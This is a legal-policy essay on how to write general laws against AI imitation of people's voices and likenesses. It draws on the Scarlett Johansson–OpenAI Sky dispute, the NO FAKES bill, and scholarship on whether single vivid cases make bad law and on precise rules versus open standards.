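# How to write general law on AI imitation of people's voices and likenesses

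## The Sky dispute and the law on imitating people

AI systems can produce convincing recordings of real people saying things they never said, and convincing videos of them doing things they never did. Lawmakers in the United States and elsewhere are now deciding who may make and publish such material. Most of the public argument has concerned famous people, but a law also has to cover the unknown voice actor, the private citizen whose neighbour clones her voice, the man who happens to sound like a film star, the satirist, and the family of a dead singer. The question is how to word a law that judges can apply to all of these cases, not only the one in the news when it was passed.

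The AI imitation dispute that newspapers covered most was the one in May 2024 between the actress Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

### The dispute

In the 2013 film *Her*, Johansson voiced Samantha, an AI system who forms an intimate relationship with a man. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it his favourite film. In September 2023, by Johansson's account, he offered to hire her as a voice of ChatGPT and told her that people would find her voice comforting. She declined for personal reasons.

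That same month OpenAI introduced five ChatGPT voices, including one called Sky. In *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, the blogger thezvi quotes the journalist Nitasha Tiku, who heard Sky at a demonstration in September 2023 and told the executive in charge that it sounded like Johansson. When she asked whether OpenAI had intended this, he said it had not.

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI used Sky to demonstrate GPT-4o, a new model that could hold a spoken conversation, and Altman posted one word online, "her". Two days earlier he had contacted Johansson's agent to ask Johansson to reconsider, but the demonstration went ahead before they could speak. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a reporter that the company had not designed the voice to mimic Johansson.

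Johansson's lawyers wrote to OpenAI twice, asking exactly how it had made the voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky about a week after the demonstration. Johansson then published a statement saying she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at the voice, which she said her closest friends could not tell from her own. She also asked for legislation. Altman replied that OpenAI had never intended the voice to resemble hers and had cast the actress behind Sky before approaching Johansson.

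OpenAI's dates support Altman on the order of events. According to the company's timeline, quoted in RightsTech's *He Said, 'Her' Said*, its casting call went out on 10 May 2023, four months before Altman first made Johansson an offer. More than 400 actors sent in recordings within a week, and an internal team chose five. RightsTech also reports that the *Washington Post* confirmed many of the details. The Sky actress's agent told the paper that, according to the actress, OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her. Its reporters heard short recordings from her first voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. The actress, who has stayed anonymous, said that the people who know her closely had never compared her to Johansson.

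thezvi lists four questions that OpenAI's public statements left open. Did the company choose the actress because she sounded like Johansson? Did she try to sound like Johansson? Did engineers adjust the voice to bring it closer? Did they train the system on recordings of Johansson? The *Post*'s evidence counts heavily against the last two, since a voice that already sounded like Sky at the audition needed no adjusting and no help from Johansson's films. It also makes deliberate mimicry by the actress unlikely. On the first question it is nearly silent. Somebody at OpenAI picked five voices out of 400, and a person with a particular film in mind could pick a soundalike (a person or synthetic voice that resembles someone else's) without a word to the actress or her agent. Acoustic analysis can measure how alike two voices are, but it can't recover the motive for choosing one of them.

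There is no public record of Johansson suing over Sky, and no court has ruled on whether the voice broke any law. Nobody at OpenAI had to answer those four questions under oath. thezvi, who says he is not a lawyer, thought she would have won easily, and pointed to the singer Bette Midler's earlier victory over Ford, which had used an imitator in a car advertisement. RightsTech was much less sure, and worried that if Johansson had won, employers might have been afraid to hire the Sky actress to speak in her own voice.

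### Digital replicas and voice cloning

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made voice or image of a real person, in something that person did not perform or in a performance that someone has materially altered. Examples include a song in a singer's cloned voice and a video that puts a politician at a meeting she never attended. The term is neutral, since many people agree to replicas of themselves and are paid for them. By OpenAI's account, Sky was a digital replica made with the consent of the actress whose voice it was. Johansson complained that it was also a replica of her. Whether one synthetic voice can belong in law to two people depends on identifiability, meaning whether listeners would recognise a particular person in it.

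An AI model can now copy a person's voice from a recording as short as a voicemail greeting. Developers train the model on recordings of many speakers, from which it learns how voices differ. Given a short sample of a new speaker and some text, it then generates audio of the text in that speaker's timbre and accent. Microsoft researchers showed in 2023 that a model called VALL-E could do this from a three-second recording. In January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS, a model that anyone can download and that also works from about three seconds of speech.

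In March 2024, weeks before the dispute, OpenAI recommended safeguards for any broad release of voice cloning. In a post that thezvi quotes, it called for a check that the original speaker had knowingly agreed and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. thezvi remarks that Johansson should have been first on such a list. That is fair, but most people whose voices can now be cloned from three seconds of audio would never be on it. The consent check could help them, but it would not stop a company from imitating a voice by hiring someone who sounds similar.

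### The law already in place

In the United States, the existing law that best fits voice cloning is the right of publicity, a right to control certain uses, chiefly commercial, of one's name, voice or likeness (a person's recognisable appearance). It is mostly state law, made partly by statute and partly by judges' decisions, and states differ on whether it covers digital replicas and whether it lasts after death. Celebrities have brought most of the well-known cases because their voices help sell products.

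Privacy law protects a person's dignity and peace of mind, so it matters less whether the person is famous. Many American states let people sue for "false light" when someone publicises something misleading and highly offensive about them. Much of continental Europe goes further and recognises personality rights, which give everyone some control over the use of their image and often their voice. German courts, for instance, derive a general right of personality from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free personal development.

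Trademark law deals with confusion among buyers. Under the federal Lanham Act, a performer can sue over an advertisement that misleads people into thinking she endorsed the product. Some individuals are also looking to trademark law more broadly to protect their names and likenesses. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a briefing by the law firm Manatt, describes this as one of the "emerging alternate paths". Trademark law offers little, however, to a person whom no buyer would recognise.

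Copyright covers works and recordings, but not a voice itself. US copyright law expressly lets people make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one. In 2023 an anonymous TikTok user released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-made voices imitating Drake and the Weeknd, and Universal Music had it taken off TikTok and YouTube. According to *The Verge*, Universal based its copyright notice on an unlicensed sample at the start of the track. Without that sample, Universal would have found it much harder to get the song removed.

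Data protection law governs what organisations do with information about people. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, and a company that feeds it into a cloning system needs a lawful ground such as consent. The regulation does not cover the dead or purely household activities, and it applies mainly to the recordings that go into a system. If the voice comes from a different speaker, as OpenAI says Sky's did, the developer may never have handled any data about the person listeners think they hear.

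### The Copyright Office's case for a federal law

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, made the first official argument for a general federal law. It had opened an inquiry into AI in August 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments. On 31 July 2024 it published the first part of its findings, on digital replicas. It concluded that existing laws were too narrow and varied too much from state to state. It recommended that Congress create a new right aimed at replicas realistic enough to pass for authentic recordings, whether or not AI had produced them.

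The Office wanted the right to belong to every individual, including people whose identities have no commercial value. Its proposal would have made people liable for distributing a replica, but not for creating one, and only if they actually knew that it depicted a particular person without permission. Liability would have covered non-commercial uses too, which many right of publicity laws leave out. People could license their voice and likeness but could not sell the right outright. The Office was less enthusiastic about protection after death, and advised that any post-mortem right should be limited in time.

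Online platforms could avoid liability by removing material after a complaint, a procedure called notice and takedown. States could still give people stronger protection. The Office declined to recommend protecting artistic style.

On free speech, the office recommended that courts weigh a set of factors in each case, and it advised against a list of exempt categories such as news or parody. It reasoned that a flexible test would cope better with unforeseen uses, but under such a test a satirist cannot know before publishing how a judge will weigh the factors. Later drafters did not follow this approach. The office's recommendations, which had no legal force, read quite differently from a response to one actress's complaint because the office began by considering the whole range of people with something to lose.

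### The NO FAKES bill

Johansson's dispute over Sky gave the NO FAKES bill publicity, but it can't have prompted the bill. Senators Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats, and Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis, both Republicans, had published a discussion draft in October 2023, seven months before the dispute. Hollywood actors were on strike at the time, partly over studios' plans for their digital likenesses, and "Heart on My Sleeve" had come out recently.

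The senators introduced the bill in July 2024, and House members followed with a companion that autumn. Neither version advanced before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025, as Senator Amy Klobuchar's office announced in *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*. More than 400 artists, including Johansson, signed a letter of support, and OpenAI supports the bill too. Since both sides of the Sky dispute endorse the bill, either one of them has misjudged it or it does not clearly settle their dispute.

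A fourth version appeared on 20 May 2026. Manatt considers its most significant change to be a procedure for users to contest the removal of their posts, a response to critics who feared that platforms would delete lawful speech on demand. The printed text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4591* (2026), lists sixteen senators as sponsors, eight from each party.

In June the Trump administration was offering to back the bill, along with child safety and age verification measures, in exchange for federal law displacing state AI laws (preemption), according to Stan (2026), *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (Manfredi, 2026) reported that the committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, a summary by the public affairs firm Cogent Strategies, records that the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted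 Cruz and Eric Schmitt nevertheless raised First Amendment concerns at that meeting, and that the Democrat Alex Padilla commented on the obligations for digital platforms. The committee formally reported the bill on 24 June, with an amendment that replaced the whole text.

The bill has not advanced since. On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on a Politico report, Cruz argued that the law might apply to AI-made images like those President Trump shares, or to satire from *The Onion*. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and presented it as a tool against scams. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go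 AI-related bill there is".

On 21 November Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the bill (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*), and as of early December it is not law. The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses, and Coons and his colleagues would have to introduce it again. Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, but he can still object to a request for unanimous consent, so a new majority that wants the bill may have to find time for a full debate and vote.

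## Why one dispute is a poor basis for a general rule

In May 2024, Johansson asked for legislation that would bind millions of people who had no part in her dispute with OpenAI. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether a single dispute is a good basis for such general rules. They have mostly discussed judges, who make law while deciding cases, but much of the argument also applies to a legislator responding to a dispute in the news.

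### What makes a law general

A general law is written in terms of kinds of people, acts and harms rather than particular individuals, so swapping the parties' names doesn't change the outcome.

Someone might argue that Johansson should win because OpenAI used a voice like hers after she had refused to provide one. Lawmakers can quickly test that argument by replacing her with an unknown actor and OpenAI with a small games studio, while keeping the refusal and the similar voice. If they no longer think the actor should win, the argument depended on something unstated, probably Johansson's fame or OpenAI's wealth. A lawmaker who thinks fame should count can say so in the law, and then has to defend it.

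Some laws are openly written for one dispute. In 2005 the US Congress passed an act that let the parents of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman, sue in federal court over the withdrawal of her feeding tube. It gave no other family that right. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer points out in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that many state constitutions forbid such special laws, though the federal Constitution does not. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is general despite its title, which alludes to a dead singer, because it protects every individual. Court orders can be specific to one person. When Indian judges protect named celebrities, they are deciding those people's cases, and only the judges' reasons need to be general.

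Judges can apply a similar test to their own reasons. The legal scholar Herbert Wechsler argued in 1959 that a court should rest its decision only on a principle it is willing to follow in later cases. Schauer concludes from this that if a court can reach the right result today only by adopting a bad rule, it may do less harm by deciding today's case wrongly.

A law can pass the name-swap test and still be a bad one. The phrase "any actress who has played an AI system in a film and then turned down an AI company" names nobody, but it may describe only one person. Even a law that covers a large class of people may suit only a few of them, which is the danger Schauer is concerned with.

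### From a vivid case to a bad rule

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, praised the common law, which judges build up through their decisions, because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Schauer thinks this order may be a defect.

His argument starts from the fact that judges make rules. When a higher court gives a reason for its decision, lower courts follow that reason in other cases, so it governs a whole class of disputes. To choose a good rule, the judge needs an idea of what the other disputes in that class are like, but she has seen one in great detail and hardly any of the rest.

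Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which they call the availability heuristic. Someone buying insurance a week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another. Schauer argues that a judge will likewise tend to think the case before her is more typical than it is. Warning her may not help much, because people keep using the first example they meet as a reference point even when they know they shouldn't. She also has to decide the case and wants to treat the people in it fairly, so she picks the rule that gives the right result for them. If their case is unusual, the rule will fit the other cases it covers badly.

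Few lawyers would dispute that judges make rules that cover other people, but it is less certain that experienced judges reason like the subjects of psychology experiments. Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), a reply to Schauer, describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon that comes close to the legal situation. Participants had to decide whether a man was liable for an allegedly defamatory message on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether such boards were like newspapers. The researchers told some participants good things about the man's character and others bad things. This changed not only their verdicts but also their opinion of whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. The participants were not judges, so the result is only suggestive, but a judge who sympathises with an actress might similarly find that two voices sound more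 alike.

Schauer's main legal example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1964. A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued the newspaper over small errors in an advertisement by civil rights campaigners, and a jury had awarded him $500,000. The court ruled that public officials suing for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. That rule protected the campaigners, but it also protects a newspaper that carelessly accuses an honest official of theft. Schauer argues that the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had simply asked them for one on libelling officials, though he doesn't say the rule is wrong. He adds that no other country had adopted it in the following forty years, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since American law is unusually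 protective of speech in general. Nobody can test what rule the justices would have written in a less dramatic case, and Schauer admits that his own examples may be untypical.

Schauer also concedes that legislatures have the same weakness, and he later made this the main point of *The Trouble with Cases*, written with the economist Richard Zeckhauser (Schauer and Zeckhauser 2010). They use the term "celebrity case" for one that shapes policy because its people or facts are extraordinary. They list several American statutes named after victims. The Brady Law on gun control, for example, is named after a press secretary whom a gunman wounded while trying to kill President Reagan, though gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. They compare a case to an object that casts a shadow. The shadow covers the situations that resemble the case in the ways that matter,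 and a policy should apply to those, but lawmakers tend to think the shadow is much bigger than it is. A legislator can at least choose to ignore a vivid story, which a judge with a case to decide can't do.

### When judges know better and still bend the rule

In Schauer's account, judges make poor rules because they misjudge how typical a case is. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani 2021) presents a mathematical model in which judges know which rule is best but sometimes choose a worse one.

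One of his examples is Cindy Lee Garcia, an actress who answered a casting call for an adventure film set in the Arabian desert. The film-makers dubbed over her lines with insults to the prophet Muhammad, and she received death threats after the trailer for *Innocence of Muslims* appeared on YouTube. She sued to have it taken down, claiming copyright in her performance. Copyright law normally treats only people with artistic control over a film as its authors, since otherwise every extra could block its release. In 2014 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, still ruled for her two to one, but a larger panel of the court reversed the decision the next year. Her real grievance was that the film-makers had made her appear to say hateful things, a harm that copyright law does not address.

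The model concerns facts like these, which matter to the judge but can't be part of the legal rule. It can be restated in terms of voices. Let *x* be how closely a synthetic voice resembles the plaintiff's, and *y* how blameless its maker was, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an ideal law would hold the maker liable whenever *x* is greater than *y*, but the actual law can depend only on resemblance, so the court has to pick a threshold *r* and hold makers liable when *x* exceeds it. If all combinations of *x* and *y* are equally common, the best threshold is ½.

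The judge cares about having a good rule and about getting today's case right. Shahshahani writes her satisfaction as

U = −|*r* − ½| + *e* (if today's case comes out right), or U = −|*r* − ½| (if it does not),

where *e* is the importance of today's case to her. Now imagine a company that set out to exploit an actress and produced a moderately similar voice, with *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.1. It ought to lose, but under a threshold of ½ it wins. The judge can make it lose by lowering the threshold to 0.4. That costs her 0.1 in the quality of the rule, so she will do it if *e* is more than 0.1. From then on, a maker whose product has a resemblance of 0.45 will lose too, even if he had never heard of the plaintiff.

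It follows that a more important case is more likely to distort the rule, because the judge will accept more distortion to decide it correctly. A case close to the threshold is also more likely to distort the rule, but it does less damage because a small shift in the rule is enough to change the outcome. If the law can take account of every relevant fact, no case distorts it, however famous the parties. Here Shahshahani is more optimistic than Schauer, who thinks that even ordinary cases mislead. The result about relevant facts is the most useful for someone drafting a statute. If blame matters, the statute should mention it, so that judges needn't stretch the meaning of "resembles" to express their disapproval of a defendant.

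The model can't show how often any of this happens. It also assumes that later judges must follow the rule, which is truer of some courts than others.

### What drafters miss without a case

The traditional defence of making law from cases is that real disputes contain things nobody would have thought of. Rachlinski's examples of what happens without them include the RICO statute, which Congress wrote to fight the Mafia and which people have since used against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Someone drafting a law on voice cloning without knowing about the Sky dispute would probably picture a person feeding recordings of a victim into a computer. She might never think of a company that hires an actress whose natural voice sounds like someone else's, and so she might forget to say what rights that actress has.

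Judges also have ways of looking beyond the case at hand. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), accepts Schauer's basic point but thinks he is too severe. A judge searching earlier decisions for a rule will come across other facts, including cases in which an inconvenient rule worked well. If no rule applies, the judge looks for analogies. Sherwin's example is a dispute over a cave between the owner of the land above and the owner of the entrance. Earlier courts had given minerals to the owner of the surface, so the judge considers whether the same rule makes sense for caves. Sherwin considers analogy weak as a form of logic, but values it because the search makes the judge think about more than one situation.

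How much a judge learns from reading other cases depends on which cases she finds, and in disputes over voices and likenesses most will involve celebrities. If she hears a claim by Scarlett Johansson and then reads Bette Midler's case, she will learn something about advertising but very little about a private citizen whose neighbour clones her voice.

Schauer also doubts that later cases will correct a bad rule. Litigation is expensive, so people tend to settle when an existing rule makes the outcome clear, even if the rule is bad, and the court never gets the case that would have let it change the rule. Shahshahani, however, finds in his model that campaigning lawyers with a modest influence over which cases courts hear will improve the law on average, even if they want a rule far from the ideal one. They avoid cases whose peculiar facts would move the law away from what they want, and many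 of those cases would have produced a bad rule by anyone's standards. The lawyers make the law worse if they have great influence and extreme views.

Even good rulings may take a long time to settle a field. In an appendix, Schauer and Zeckhauser simulate a court that has already decided 100 cases. They treat a new case as settled only if the defendant behaved at least as badly in every respect as an earlier defendant who lost, or at least as well in every respect as one who won. When only one fact matters, fewer than 2% of new cases remain open. The share rises to more than 20% with two facts, almost half with three, and practically all with ten. A dispute over an AI voice can easily involve eight relevant facts: fame, resemblance, realism, intention, consent, commercial purpose, labelling and whether the person is alive. Real lawyers make looser comparisons than the simulation allows, so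 they would settle more cases. Still, the result suggests that waiting for the courts could leave voice actors and AI companies unsure of the law for years.

A legislature can act at once and cover everyone, but it can also make mistakes on a larger scale. Rachlinski's example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built where a chemical company had buried thousands of barrels of waste. In the late 1970s the barrels leaked into gardens and basements. Congress responded with a law, CERCLA, that made past and present landowners as well as dumpers pay for cleaning up waste sites, whether or not they had been careless. This suited Love Canal, which had one polluter that was easy to identify and able to pay. At many other sites some polluters had gone bankrupt, so the few remaining companies had to bear the whole cost. The law also set cleanup standards that made sense for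 homes but were wasteful on empty land.

Rachlinski blames Congress for what statisticians call overfitting, which means adjusting a model so closely to one set of data that it predicts new data badly. He doesn't blame it for reacting to Love Canal, which may have drawn attention to a real problem. Statisticians can measure how well a model fits, but legislatures have no routine check of this kind. He argues that courts can do less damage because they can only award money or issue orders to the parties, and they see the same problem again from different sides. He concludes, against the usual view, that courts may be better at dealing with vivid disasters, and legislatures with long-standing problems that they can study at leisure. AI imitation has some features of both. The Copyright Office's inquiry, which drew 10,000 comments, was much closer to Rachlinski's idea of careful study than a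 hearing with one famous witness would be.

### Vanna White's robot

In the early 1990s the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether Samsung could infringe Vanna White's rights by using a robot that reminded people of her. Samsung had run a series of humorous advertisements set in the future. Quimbee's *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, a summary for law students, describes one that showed a robot in a dress and pearls turning letters on a game show. White did this job on *Wheel of Fortune*. Samsung had not named her, and the robot didn't have her face.

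White sued under a California statute that protects a person's likeness, and under the state's judge-made right of publicity. In 1992 the court rejected the statutory claim, because a robot was not her likeness, but let the right of publicity claim go to a jury. The majority reasoned that if the law protected only a fixed list of things such as names and faces, clever advertisers would find other ways to exploit celebrities. It therefore asked whether Samsung had appropriated her identity, by whatever means. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

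Samsung asked for a larger group of judges to reconsider the ruling. The Ninth Circuit refused in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1993), and Judge Alex Kozinski dissented. "Overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it," he wrote, in a passage that Vogele (2004) quotes with admiration in *Old Kozinski opinion*. Kozinski argued that new work always builds on older work, and that the majority had created a right against merely calling a celebrity to mind. Copyright law has exceptions for parody and fair use and leaves ideas free for anyone to take, but the new right had none of these limits.

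Both sides had a point. The majority noticed a real gap that the case had revealed, since nobody drafting a list of protected attributes would have anticipated a robot in a dress. But they closed the gap with a rule much wider than the case required. The word "identity" covers everyone, so the rule passes the name-swap test. In practice it helps almost only famous people, because a wig and a board of letters can only remind people of someone they already know. Applied to Sky, the rule would make Johansson's claim fairly easy, since many listeners thought of her, but it would not help the actress whose natural voice it was. The court could have ruled for White on narrower grounds, for example by limiting the right to advertisements that copy a performer's costume and professional role. Schauer recommends such narrow rulings when a court has seen few similar cases.

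### California's dead celebrities

In the 1980s, a legislature also based a general rule on one dispute. Bela Lugosi played Count Dracula in the 1931 film. After he died in 1956, Universal Pictures kept licensing his image as the Count for merchandise, and his widow and son sued for the profits. In 1979 the Supreme Court of California ruled against them, holding that his right to exploit his name and face ended when he died and, unlike a copyright, could not be inherited.

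California's legislators disagreed, and passed what became known as the Celebrities Rights Act, which took effect in 1985. It gave heirs control over the use of a dead person's name, voice and likeness on products and in advertising for fifty years. In 1999 the legislature extended this to seventy years and named the law after Fred Astaire, whose widow had campaigned for it. In May 2007 a federal judge in New York held that Marilyn Monroe could not have left such a right in her will, because she died in 1962, before the act existed. Within months, California extended the law to cover people who had died before it took effect. The change didn't help Monroe's estate, because the courts later found that she was legally a resident of New York when she died.

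Each of these three steps followed a dispute or campaign over one dead film star. The stars' influence is clearest in the definition of who has the right. The act protected a "deceased personality", meaning someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at the time of death. Lugosi, Astaire and Monroe all met that condition. A schoolteacher would not have, even if a company put her photograph on a product a week after her funeral and her family found it unbearable. The legislature later added people whose likeness becomes valuable because of their death, including some victims of notorious crimes.

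The act's commercial value condition is sensible if its purpose was to stop companies from taking income that would otherwise go to a performer's family. But it would be a mistake to copy that condition into a law about AI-made videos of the dead without asking whether the new law has the same purpose. A mother who finds a chatbot speaking in her dead son's voice would object even if no licensing fees had been lost.

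### The untypical facts of Sky

Johansson's position in 2024 was unusual in at least four ways, and drafters who thought any of these was essential could write it into a law.

| Fact | Rule it suggests | Who would lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Her voice is famous around the world | Protect only voices that the public widely recognises | An unknown voice actor whose clients replace her with a clone |
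| She had refused an offer from OpenAI | Make liability depend on an earlier refusal | Anyone whom the imitator never asked |
| Altman posted "her" on the day of the demonstration | Require a public hint at the person imitated | Victims of imitators who keep quiet |
| She could hire lawyers and attract reporters | Leave victims to bring their own lawsuits | People who can't afford to sue |

A law that applied only after a refusal would be perverse, though the refusal is the most tempting of these details to include because it makes OpenAI's conduct look so much worse. Only companies that had asked permission and been refused would be at risk, so lawyers would advise their clients not to ask.

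The refusal and Altman's post are better understood as evidence of whether OpenAI meant to imitate Johansson. A law can make intention matter without saying how anyone must prove it. In another case the proof might be an email, a casting brief or a file of someone's stolen recordings. Johansson's fame is also partly evidence, because it helps explain why so many listeners recognised the same person in Sky, but a voice actor's family and regular clients may recognise her just as surely.

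The rule a drafter favors also depends on whose side of the dispute they start from. A drafter who starts with Johansson will want a rule against selling a voice that people take for hers, which could put the anonymous actress out of work. One who starts with the actress will want a rule that people may always sell their own natural voices, which would let any company get around a refusal by holding auditions until it found a soundalike.

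Considering several cases together is probably the best protection against this. Rachlinski describes an experiment in which Cass Sunstein and colleagues asked people to set punitive damages for an outrageous fraud and for a serious injury caused by a dangerous product. People who saw only one of the cases awarded more for the fraud, while people who saw both awarded more for the injury, presumably because the comparison reminded them that physical harm is usually worse than losing money. A drafter could compare Johansson's complaint with that of a woman whose cloned voice a fraudster has used to rob her parents. The woman isn't famous, nobody made her an offer, and the fraudster has left no hints, so she would have no claim under a law that required fame, an offer or hints.

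## Precise rules and open standards

A law that passes the name-swap test can be either precise or open. "No AI voices in political advertisements" and "treat other people's voices fairly" both apply to everyone. A radio producer could follow the ban without consulting a lawyer, but could only guess at what fairness requires.

### One clause in three forms

Lawyers call a legal command a rule if the legislature fixes its content in advance, and a standard if a court decides its content when applying it. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A principle is broader. It names a value, such as privacy or free expression, and leaves the court to weigh it against other values.

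A ban on cloned voices could take any of these forms:

- As a rule: "No one may send or broadcast more than ten seconds of a computer-made copy of a living person's voice without that person's signed consent."
- As a standard: "No one may send or broadcast a realistic computer-made copy of a living person's voice if doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances."
- As a principle: "Everyone has a right to their own voice, with due regard for other people's freedom of expression."

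Suppose a fraudster sends a woman nine seconds of her grandson's cloned voice, begging for bail money, and a local radio station plays twelve seconds of its weatherman's cloned voice, jokingly wishing a colleague a happy birthday. The rule allows the fraudster's clip but forbids the station's. A judge applying the standard would very probably decide both cases correctly, though the station's lawyer couldn't have promised that beforehand. Under the principle, the judge would first have to decide how much a voice matters compared with a joke, and another judge might disagree.

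This is a silly rule, and a legislature could write a better one that dealt with fraud and jokes separately. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how finely a law sorts behaviour from when someone decides the details. People who complain that rules catch both too much and too little are often comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard. But a rule can be detailed, and a judge can apply a standard crudely, for instance by asking only whether the imitator made money.

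Real statutes mix precise rules and open standards. New York's law on the voices and likenesses of the dead, as printed in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, provides protection for forty years after death and entitles a successful claimant to at least $2,000. But it sets an open standard for online services, which must remove a replica of a dead performer "as soon as is technically and practically feasible" after the estate complains. For intimate images, including AI-made ones, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 instead gives platforms 48 hours, as Sheffner (2026) notes in *From Merchandise to Movies*. A victim can easily tell whether a platform has missed that deadline, but a forum run by one volunteer gets no more time than Facebook does.

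### Kaplow's cost argument

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, had earlier treated the choice between the two forms largely as a question of cost. To write a good rule, legislators have to study the situations it will cover and agree on an answer for each. A standard lets them skip much of this work, but judges and lawyers then have to do it, possibly again in every case. A rule therefore costs more to write and less to apply, so it is cheaper overall when similar cases are frequent.

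Imagine that a rule costs 1,000 units to draft and 1 unit each time a court decides a case, while a standard costs 100 units to draft and 20 per case. After *n* cases the totals are

rule: 1,000 + *n*

standard: 100 + 20*n*

They are equal when 19*n* = 900, so *n* is about 47. The legislature should choose the standard if it expects fewer cases than that and the rule if it expects more.

The comparison so far leaves out the cost of wrong results. Suppose each one costs society 50 units, because a fraudster keeps the money he took or a comedian loses her show. If the rule gives the wrong result in 20% of cases and the standard in 10%, errors add an average of 10 units per case under the rule and 5 under the standard. The rule's total cost now takes 64 cases to fall to the level of the standard's. The table gives this result and some variations, all with invented figures.

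| Costs included | Rule, per case | Standard, per case | Rule is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding cases only | 1 | 20 | 47 cases |
| Deciding, plus errors costing 50 each (rule wrong in 20% of cases, standard in 10%) | 11 | 25 | 64 cases |
| The same error rates, but errors costing 200 each | 41 | 40 | Never |
| Errors costing 50 each, but judges get the standard wrong in 25% of cases | 11 | 32.5 | 41 cases |
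| Deciding, plus 100 people taking legal advice for every case (0.1 each under the rule, 1 under the standard) | 11 | 120 | 8 cases |

At the error rates in the second row, the rule never catches up with the standard if a mistake costs 190 units or more. This is a good argument for letting judges consider everything when mistakes are very costly, provided that judges make fewer mistakes than the rule does. If judges are inconsistent, the standard loses this advantage and the rule catches up sooner than it would if errors were not counted.

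The last row probably matters most for AI imitation. Kaplow's analysis includes people who need to know the law before they act, and who are more likely to obey it if they can easily find out what it requires. Very few of them reach a courtroom. When Sheffner wrote his article, he knew of no lawsuit under the digital replica provisions that five states had enacted since 2020. Court cases alone would not have justified the extra work of drafting precise rules in those states, but advertisers, studios and voice actors also have to decide what they may do, and platforms have to make far more such decisions about other people's uploads.

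A standard can become something like a rule over time. Once an appeal court has held that a birthday joke is reasonable, later judges don't have to decide the question again. Schauer and Zeckhauser's simulation suggests that this would happen slowly for AI voices, because so many facts can matter. Rules can go out of date, and if legislators had to rewrite one after every 40 cases, at 1,000 units each time, it would never become cheaper than the standard.

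### Wording that names no technology

Legislators often try to avoid such rewriting by making a law technology-neutral, which means wording it in terms of effects on people rather than the tools used. The US Copyright Act of 1976, for example, protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) presents the usual argument for neutrality, which is that Congress should need to update a neutral law less often and that people who do the same thing with different machines should get the same treatment.

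New York's privacy law, which dates from 1903, is neutral about tools in this way. The present text, in New York State Senate's *Right of privacy*, makes it an offence to use a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent. It covers a cloned voice as well as a photograph. But this neutrality didn't help people whose voices advertisers used before 1995, when the legislature first protected voices, according to *New York* in Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws by the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman.

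Sheffner, a Motion Picture Association lawyer writing in his own name, observes that ordinary right of publicity laws are also technology-neutral and already cover AI replicas in advertisements. He says they failed to stop other replicas because many of the laws reach only commercial uses, and because a federal statute protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. Neither reason concerns how the laws described technology. If he is right, legislators who wanted to close the gap had to change which acts were unlawful and who was liable, and they could have done so without mentioning computers.

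The case against neutral wording comes mainly from copyright scholarship. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argued that neutral wording undermines its own goals. Legislators who extend a law to every future tool can't know what harm that will do. Someone who banned "imitating another person's voice" in 1980, thinking of impressionists in advertisements, would not have considered a patient who has lost her speech and uses a synthetic voice that happens to resemble a stranger's. A neutral law can also lock in the values of the year it passed. And because Congress assumes that such a law never needs updating, it may leave people to dispute the law's unclear boundaries for decades.

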